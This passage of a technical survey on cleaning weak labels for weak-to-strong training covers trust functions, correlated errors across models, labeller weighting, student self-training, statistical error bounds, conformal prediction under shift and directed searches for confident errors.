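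It is less clear how much the filter raised purity in chess. Qwen3-0.6B solves only 6.9% of the test puzzles. If it were equally accurate on the puzzles used to evaluate the trust function, a constant score of 0.069 would have a Brier score of 0.064. The trust function's Brier score was 0.113, which is too high for a score with an ECE of 0.022 unless more than 6.9% of the labels were right. The unfiltered labels were probably much more accurate than that, which would also explain why students learned so much from randomly chosen ones.

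A trust function depends heavily on the format of the task. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its AUROC fell to 0.556, barely better than guessing. So a developer needs gold labels from a task with the same kind of question and answer, but not necessarily from the same dataset.

### Agreement between models

A developer without any gold labels can have several models answer each question and keep only the labels they agree on. This takes extra compute. It works well if the models make different mistakes, but language models often choose the same wrong answer.

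*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

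The effect on a filter depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose two models each have accuracy $a$ on a group of questions, and one model's success on a question doesn't depend on the other's. If they choose the same wrong answer in a share $s$ of the cases where both are wrong, the purity of the labels they agree on is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+s(1-a)^2}.$$

On easy questions with $a=0.9$, purity is above 99% whether $s$ is $1/3$ or $0.6$. On hard questions with $a=0.4$, it is 57% if $s=1/3$ and 43% if $s=0.6$, which is barely better than the original 40%. Requiring agreement makes the labels worse once $s$ exceeds $a/(1-a)$. At $s=0.6$, this happens on any group of questions where the models are right less than 37.5% of the time.

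Choosing better models or models from different companies doesn't stop them from sharing errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy had a larger effect. Their regression predicts that two models from different companies choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy, and on about 52% if both are one standard deviation below. Wrong gold labels could explain part of this trend, since two good models that give the true answer to a mislabelled question are counted as sharing an error.

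Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested agreement by training students on the questions where two small supervisors gave the same answer. The students averaged 72.0% accuracy across the five question-answering datasets, compared with 71.8% for students trained on random weak labels. The three largest Qwen students did worse than with random weak labels.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that accurate models agree more often by chance. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the probability that two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For questions with $m$ options, the agreement expected from independent models is

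$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the two models assign to the right answer. The similarity is then

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$\kappa$ is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent ones would, and 1 for models that always agree. For example, if two models that are always certain of their answers each get 60% of four-option questions right, the expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.41. If they give the same answer 70% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.49.

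Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 language models, more capable models from different developers were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend probably isn't just due to difficulty. But models make more joint errors on hard questions, so checking whether they agree can still miss many more wrong labels on those questions.

Similarity also affects models used as judges. When Qwen2.5-72B marked written answers without an answer key, it accepted 71% of those from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama got more of the questions right in multiple-choice form (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). A larger model from the supervisor's family may therefore be too lenient when checking the supervisor's labels.

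### Weighting several labellers

A developer can give more weight to reliable labellers instead of counting every vote equally. But without gold labels, weights learned from agreement can favour labellers that make the same mistakes.

*Curating Naturally Adversarial Datasets for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pugh, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail badly. The labellers were 62 simple rules written by clinicians, not language models, and they voted on whether staff could safely ignore each of 1,315 alarms about high heart rates. Pugh and colleagues combined the votes in two ways, by majority and with Snorkel, a program that estimates each rule's accuracy from how the rules agree and disagree. They then measured accuracy as they added labels in order of decreasing confidence.

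Accuracy should have fallen as less confident labels were added, but it rose with both methods. The rank correlation between the number of labels included and their accuracy was 0.82 for majority voting and 0.96 for Snorkel, so the most confident labels were the least accurate. Several rules may use the same signal, and then one mistake can receive many votes.

Pugh and colleagues next removed rules whose votes had a correlation above 0.5 with those of other rules. This fixed the ordering for majority voting (the correlation became −0.98) but not for Snorkel (still 0.93). They got the right order with both methods only when they also reduced the confidence of labels that few rules had voted on. On alarms about low blood oxygen, removing correlated rules made majority voting rank labels in the wrong order, with a correlation of 0.89. In most of their nine datasets, confidence ranked labels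 in the right order from the start, but a developer without gold labels wouldn't know whether this was true of their own dataset.

### What the student already knows

A strong student may know the right answer when its supervisor doesn't. Burns and colleagues use this knowledge through an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own predictions. For a yes-or-no question, let $f$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w$ the supervisor's. The student trains towards

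$$(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f,$$

where $\hat f$ is 1 if $f$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. The method needs no gold labels beyond the supervisor's and almost no extra computation.

Suppose the right answer is "yes", the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If the student gives it 0.7, the target becomes $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1=0.6$, which still favors the student's correct answer. But if the supervisor gives "yes" 0.8 and the student gives it 0.3, the target is $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0=0.4$, and the student learns to answer "no" even though the supervisor's label was right.

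Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to predict when the student deserves this trust. They train the student to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question:

1. The student answers questions from a dataset with gold labels, which is ARC in the main experiments.
2. It learns to predict which of these answers are right.
3. On new questions, it trains on its own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8, and otherwise on the supervisor's label.
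4. The method moves each of the remaining weak labels slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

The table shows the accuracy of a 14B Qwen student with two supervisors. The student either judges whether a proposed answer is correct or answers a yes-or-no question about a passage (BoolQ).

| Supervisor | Test | Supervisor's accuracy | All weak labels | Auxiliary loss | Selective training | Gold labels |
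|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

Selective training did best in every row, but it was also the only method that used gold labels from ARC. Lang and colleagues tested a version that learned P(IK) from the same gold labels but didn't use it to choose between labels. With the Qwen supervisor, average accuracy over the three tasks was 83.4% for ordinary training, 84.9% for this version and 85.9% for the full method. More than half of the gain may therefore come from the extra training rather than from choosing labels.

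The auxiliary loss usually helped, but on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student ended up less accurate than GPT-2. We would expect this if the student had reinforced its own mistakes, though the accuracy figures alone can't prove it.

Selective training carries a similar risk. Replacing weak labels with the student's own answers improves the data only if the student is right more often than the supervisor on those questions. If 100 questions pass the P(IK) threshold and the student is right on 70 of them while the supervisor is right on 80, the replacement raises the number of wrong labels from 20 to 30. Training the student on its own wrong answers also makes it more confident in them. Lang and colleagues don't report how often the student's own labels were right, so we can't tell how often this happened.

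The AUROC of P(IK) on new tasks measures how well P(IK) separates questions the student gets right from those it gets wrong, so it gives some idea of when to worry.

| Test | Trained on the same task | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.921 | 0.893 |
| BoolQ | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| CosmosQA | 0.880 | 0.799 |
| WinoGrande | 0.734 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | 0.693 | 0.477 |

Lang and colleagues describe this as decent generalization, which is fair for the first three tasks. But WinoGrande and GSM8K were much harder for the student than SciQ and CosmosQA, and P(IK) was least reliable on those two. When trained on ARC, P(IK) was slightly worse than guessing on GSM8K. Training on GSM8K itself raised the AUROC to only 0.693, so the change of task explains only part of the problem.

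### Which signal helps on hard inputs?

Sampling the same supervisor repeatedly can't add much information on hard inputs, because it only gives a better estimate of the supervisor's output probabilities. A different model can add information, but only where its errors differ from the supervisor's.

The supervisor's hidden state can contain information that is missing from its output, and the chess control suggests that a trust function can use some of it. The results on olympiad problems are less encouraging. The table shows which of Qwen3-1.7B's labels the trust function kept, by difficulty rating.

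| Difficulty | Problems | Labels kept | Right among kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 80% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

Two-thirds of the problems are in the two hardest groups, but only 51 of the 416 labels kept for training the student come from them, and about four in five of those are wrong. The trust function may still have done better than chance on these groups, since the supervisor's accuracy before filtering was probably very low. With Qwen3-8B as the supervisor, 110 labels were kept from these groups, and 56% of them were wrong.

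The student is the most likely source of information that the supervisor lacks. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the students had 7 to 9 billion and were trained with the auxiliary confidence loss. Students trained only on weak labels correctly answered 72% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on gold labels got right. Students also gained more from weak labels when they were initially less similar to their supervisor. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

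But the student's knowledge isn't a safe replacement for the weak label. On questions that the supervisor got right and the gold-trained student got wrong, students trained on weak labels were right 42% of the time, so they had learned answers from the supervisor that gold-label training hadn't taught. A student that always used its own answer instead of the weak label would lose some of these. P(IK) is supposed to separate the questions the student can answer from those it can't, but it failed to do so on GSM8K, the hardest kind of task in its transfer test.

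## Checking confident labels against a small trusted sample

A developer can check a model's confident labels by drawing a small random sample of those that passed the filter, asking an expert for the right answers and counting the errors. A small sample can easily contain no errors by luck, so the developer also needs an upper confidence bound on the error rate.

### How many labels to check

Suppose the developer checks $n$ kept labels and finds $k$ wrong. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of finding $k$ errors or fewer is

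$$F(k;n,r)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}r^j(1-r)^{n-j}.$$

This chance falls as $r$ rises. The *Clopper-Pearson upper bound* is the rate $r_U$ at which it reaches a small chosen value $\delta$:

$$F(k;n,r_U)=\delta.$$

The bound falls below the true error rate $r$ only if the sample contains so few errors that $F(k;n,r)<\delta$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is therefore at or above the true rate in at least 95% of samples.

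If the developer finds no errors, the equation becomes $(1-r_U)^n=\delta$, so

$$r_U=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

For $r_U$ to be below 5%, $n$ must exceed $\log 0.05/\log 0.95=58.4$, so the developer needs 59 checked labels without an error. Each error they find raises the number:

| Errors found | Checked labels needed for a bound below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

Getting the upper bound on the error rate below 1% takes 299 checked labels with no errors. The developer also has to fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps checking labels until the bound is low enough has more chances to reach it by luck.

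### Trying several thresholds

A developer who tries ten thresholds and picks the one with the best bound is also more likely to end up with a bound that is too low. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each bound uses $\delta=0.005$, and the developer needs 104 labels without an error instead of 59.

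This correction makes strict limits hard to meet with small samples. With 200 checked labels, a developer who fixed one threshold in advance can show that the error rate is below 10% only if the sample contains at most 12 errors. The maximum drops to 8 if the developer chose among 20 thresholds. A model with a true error rate of 8% would make about 16 errors in a sample of that size, which helps explain why none of Shen's models passed at 10%.

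Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, avoid the correction by bounding the number of wrong labels that pass the filter divided by the size of the whole dataset. This share never falls as the threshold loosens. They loosen the threshold step by step and stop as soon as the upper bound exceeds the limit. The resulting share can exceed the limit only if the bound is too low at the first threshold where the true share is above the limit, so a single $\delta$ is enough. This argument doesn't work for the error rate among kept labels, which can rise or fall as the threshold loosens.

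In this method, experts label everything the filter rejects. A developer who drops the rejected labels instead gets a much weaker guarantee. For example, a 5% error limit on 1,000 labels allows up to 50 wrong ones. If only 200 labels passed the filter, those 50 could make up a quarter of the student's training data.

### Checking hard inputs separately

Suppose the developer checks 200 kept labels at random and finds no errors. The overall error rate is then below 1.5% with 95% confidence. But if only 5% of the kept labels are for hard inputs, the sample will contain about ten of them, and the bound for the hard group is

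$$1-0.05^{1/10}=0.26.$$

Even if a fifth of the hard labels were wrong, a sample of ten of them would contain no errors 11% of the time. Confidence filtering makes the problem worse when it removes mostly hard inputs, because fewer of them remain to be sampled.

The remedy is to *stratify* the sample, which means choosing how many labels to check in each group. The table gives the 95% bounds for three ways of dividing 200 checks among the groups, assuming no errors turn up.

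| Hard labels checked | Easy labels checked | Bound, hard group | Bound, easy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 59 | 141 | 4.95% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

For both bounds in the same row to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs $\delta=0.025$, which raises the 3.0% bound to 3.6%. The bound on the overall error rate is then also 3.6%, compared with 1.5% from the simple random sample. Stratifying is usually worthwhile despite this looser overall bound, because most of a supervisor's errors may be in the hard group.

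The developer has to define the groups before seeing the gold labels. Atypicality scores or disagreement among other small models can define them, because neither requires gold labels for the new data. Stratifying doesn't help if the developer splits the data by a property unrelated to the errors.

Candès and colleagues let the developer check each input with a different probability. An error on an input checked with probability $\pi$ counts as $1/\pi$ errors, so if the developer checks one easy label in four, each error found there counts as four. The Clopper-Pearson formula no longer applies, because it requires every count to be zero or one. One alternative they offer is a normal approximation, which bounds the error rate by the average plus a multiple of its standard error. This is dangerous when there are few errors. If the sample contains none, both terms are zero and the bound is zero,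 whereas Clopper-Pearson would still allow an error rate of 1.5% after 200 random checks.

### When the gold labels come from other data

These bounds apply only to the data the developer sampled from. Distribution shift isn't a problem if the checked labels are a random sample of the dataset the student will train on, but developers often want to reuse gold labels from an older dataset.

Suppose 1% of easy labels and 20% of hard ones are wrong. In a dataset with 5% hard inputs, the overall error rate is just under 2%. In a new dataset with 50% hard inputs, it is 10.5%, even though the supervisor is no worse on either kind of input. This is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability that a given answer is right for a given input does not.

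Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this in *conformal prediction*, a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The ordinary method works as follows:

1. For each of $n$ gold-labeled examples, compute a score that is high when the model's prediction fits the right answer badly.
2. Choose a cutoff that about 90% of these scores don't exceed.
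3. For a new input, keep every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the gold-labeled ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. The set therefore contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. Under covariate shift this no longer holds, so the corrected method gives each gold-labeled example $x_i$ a weight

$$w(x_i)=\frac{\text{density of }x_i\text{ in the new data}}{\text{density of }x_i\text{ in the old data}}$$

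and chooses the cutoff from the weighted scores. The new input gets a weight too, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite, to be safe.

The correction requires that the relation between inputs and right answers hasn't changed, and that every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the old. The developer must also know the weights, at least up to a constant factor, or estimate them from unlabeled inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $p$ of being new, that input's weight is $p/(1-p)$.

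They tested the correction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for prediction intervals that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The ordinary method's intervals did so 90.2% of the time without a shift, but only 82.2% after a simulated shift. Weighting brought this back up to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

These data have only five input variables. Estimating the weights for text or photographs is much harder, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that coverage is correct only if the weights are known or well approximated. The weights are easier to estimate if only the proportions of a few known groups have changed, because each group's weight is its new share divided by its old one.

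Large weights also waste gold labels. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

If a gold sample has 190 easy examples and 10 hard ones, but half of the new dataset is hard, matching the new mix means giving each easy example a weight of 0.53 and each hard one a weight of 10. The 200 weighted labels then have an effective sample size of about 38.

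Even with perfect weights, conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that the labels in a filtered dataset are accurate. A developer might keep only the labels for which the prediction set contains a single answer. If half of the sets in a two-way task contain both answers, those sets are always right, so the single answers could be wrong 20% of the time and the sets would still include the correct answer 90% of the time overall.

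### Estimating accuracy without new gold labels

A developer with plenty of unlabeled new data still can't estimate the supervisor's accuracy from its confidence scores without making assumptions about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew the old data perfectly, labels included, and the exact distribution of the new inputs couldn't work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. They would also need assumptions that determine how the right answers depend on the inputs there.

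Suppose "slow" appears in 90% of complaints and 30% of favourable reviews, and the old data contain equal numbers of each. A supervisor that labels every review with "slow" as a complaint, and every other review as favourable, is right 80% of the time. In the new data, the share of reviews containing "slow" falls from 60% to 42%. Two explanations fit:

- *Complaints have become rarer.* If they now make up 20% of reviews and people use the word as before, the supervisor's accuracy is 74%.
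- *The mix of reviews has changed, but the word means the same.* If a review with "slow" is still a complaint 75% of the time, and one without it is still favourable 87.5% of the time, accuracy is 82%.

The unlabeled reviews and the supervisor's scores are identical in both cases. A method that uses only these data will therefore give the same answer in both, however much data it has, and that answer will be wrong in at least one.

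Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a practical way to estimate the error rate on new data, called *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). On gold-labeled old data, they find the threshold $t$ at which the share of examples scoring below $t$ equals the error rate. The share of new examples scoring below the same $t$ is the estimated error rate on the new data. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the old data, and 20% of the old examples score below 0.7. If 35% of the new examples score below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 35%.

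The table compares the average error, in percentage points, of accuracy estimates from ATC and from average confidence, after temperature scaling on the old data.

| Data and shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, other photographs and drawings | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
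| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The two text results come from DistilBERT, a small language model, and the others from an image classifier. ATC was better in every row but still did badly on new subtypes of familiar classes, where classifiers tend to be overconfident. It would also fail on the car reviews from the section on distribution shift, because their scores have the same distribution as the film reviews' scores. ATC would predict 80% accuracy for the car reviews, when the true figure is 60%.

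ATC is best used as a warning. A sharp fall in estimated accuracy is a good reason to collect new gold labels, but a steady estimate doesn't prove that the labels are still accurate. ATC also doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It sets the threshold so that the share of labels above it matches the accuracy on the trusted sample, but some labels below the threshold are right and some above it are wrong.

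### Paying people to find confident errors

Random checks are good for measuring an error rate but inefficient for finding rare errors. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier for hate speech, which appears on fewer than one web page in 1,000. If the classifier misses 5% of it, someone checking pages at random would have to inspect about 20,000 to find one miss. Checking the least confident predictions finds errors faster, but it skips the errors made with high confidence.

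Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to submit web pages that a classifier would get wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents, and other people verified the submissions. An early version failed because workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find than harmful pages it had missed. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error.

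For hate speech, the classifier was wrong about 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the random samples were near the decision boundary.

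The comparison somewhat favors the workers, because they saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the figures leave out the pages they rejected. They also searched the whole web rather than a fixed dataset. A developer could use this method to discover *kinds* of confident error, but would still have to find the matching labels in the training data.

### Searching where errors cluster

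Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, search a fixed dataset automatically:

1. Take all inputs that the model assigned to one chosen class with confidence above 0.65.
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
3. Check one label from each group.
4. Repeatedly pick the next group to check, favouring groups where earlier checks found many errors and groups with few checks so far.

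This is a *multi-armed bandit* method, named after the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It also accounts for each check leaving fewer labels in the group.

In one test, the dogs in the training pictures were all black and the cats were other colours, so the model confidently labelled many white and brown dogs as cats. The search checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs more often than white cats, which the model had seen in training. On all four datasets, it came closer to the best possible search than random checking did, counting both the errors found and the effort of checking. It also beat checking the least confident labels first.

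The gain depends on whether errors cluster and whether the available features can describe the clusters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 confident labels are wrong, and the search divides the labels into 20 groups of 50. If all 50 errors are in one group, checking one label per group finds that group, and 49 more checks find the remaining errors, for a total of 69 checks. Checking 69 labels at random would find three or four errors on average. If the errors are spread evenly over the groups, the search does hardly better than random checking.

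Three of the four datasets favoured the method, because Lakkaraju and colleagues had created the errors by removing whole groups of examples from the training data. In the fourth, which was more natural, the model learned from reviews of electronics and then judged reviews of books. Attenberg and colleagues also found signs that errors cluster, without having created the clusters. A new classifier trained on some of the errors the workers found did well on the others, which it couldn't have done if the errors were unrelated.

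The errors from a directed search can't be used in the Clopper-Pearson formula. Finding 50 errors in 69 checks doesn't mean 72% of the labels are wrong, because the search focused on areas where errors were common. A developer should therefore reserve some gold labels for a random or stratified sample and use the rest for the search. A clean random sample taken after the search is also the only way to tell whether fixing the error clusters was enough.

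### Searches with language models

More recent work applies directed search to language models, though not specifically to weak labels. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) describes a fixed-budget search for factual errors. The search found 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher, an earlier automated method, at a ninth of the cost per error. The errors clustered differently across models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so a developer probably can't reuse one model's list of weak spots for another. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) covers prompts that cause no failure in a few attempts but would in many. It uses features of the prompts to decide which ones to test more times.

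Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, studied confident errors more directly, with 532 yes-or-no questions on 11 subjects. When GPT-4.1 mini had to answer every question, it got 36% wrong. More than half of these errors, or 21% of all questions, had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. When the model could decline to answer, confident errors fell to 3% of all questions, but it answered only 43%.

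Okutomi also tested which measures could predict the subjects where a more self-critical prompt would help most. Measures based only on confidence had rank correlations close to zero with the benefit (−0.07 and −0.04), though these are very uncertain with only 11 subjects. Measures that used gold labels had much higher correlations, 0.71 for the rate of confident errors and 0.85 for the overall error rate. Part of this advantage arises because Okutomi measured the benefit as a reduction in the original loss on the same questions. Using half of the questions to rank the subjects and the other half to measure the benefit would remove this overlap.
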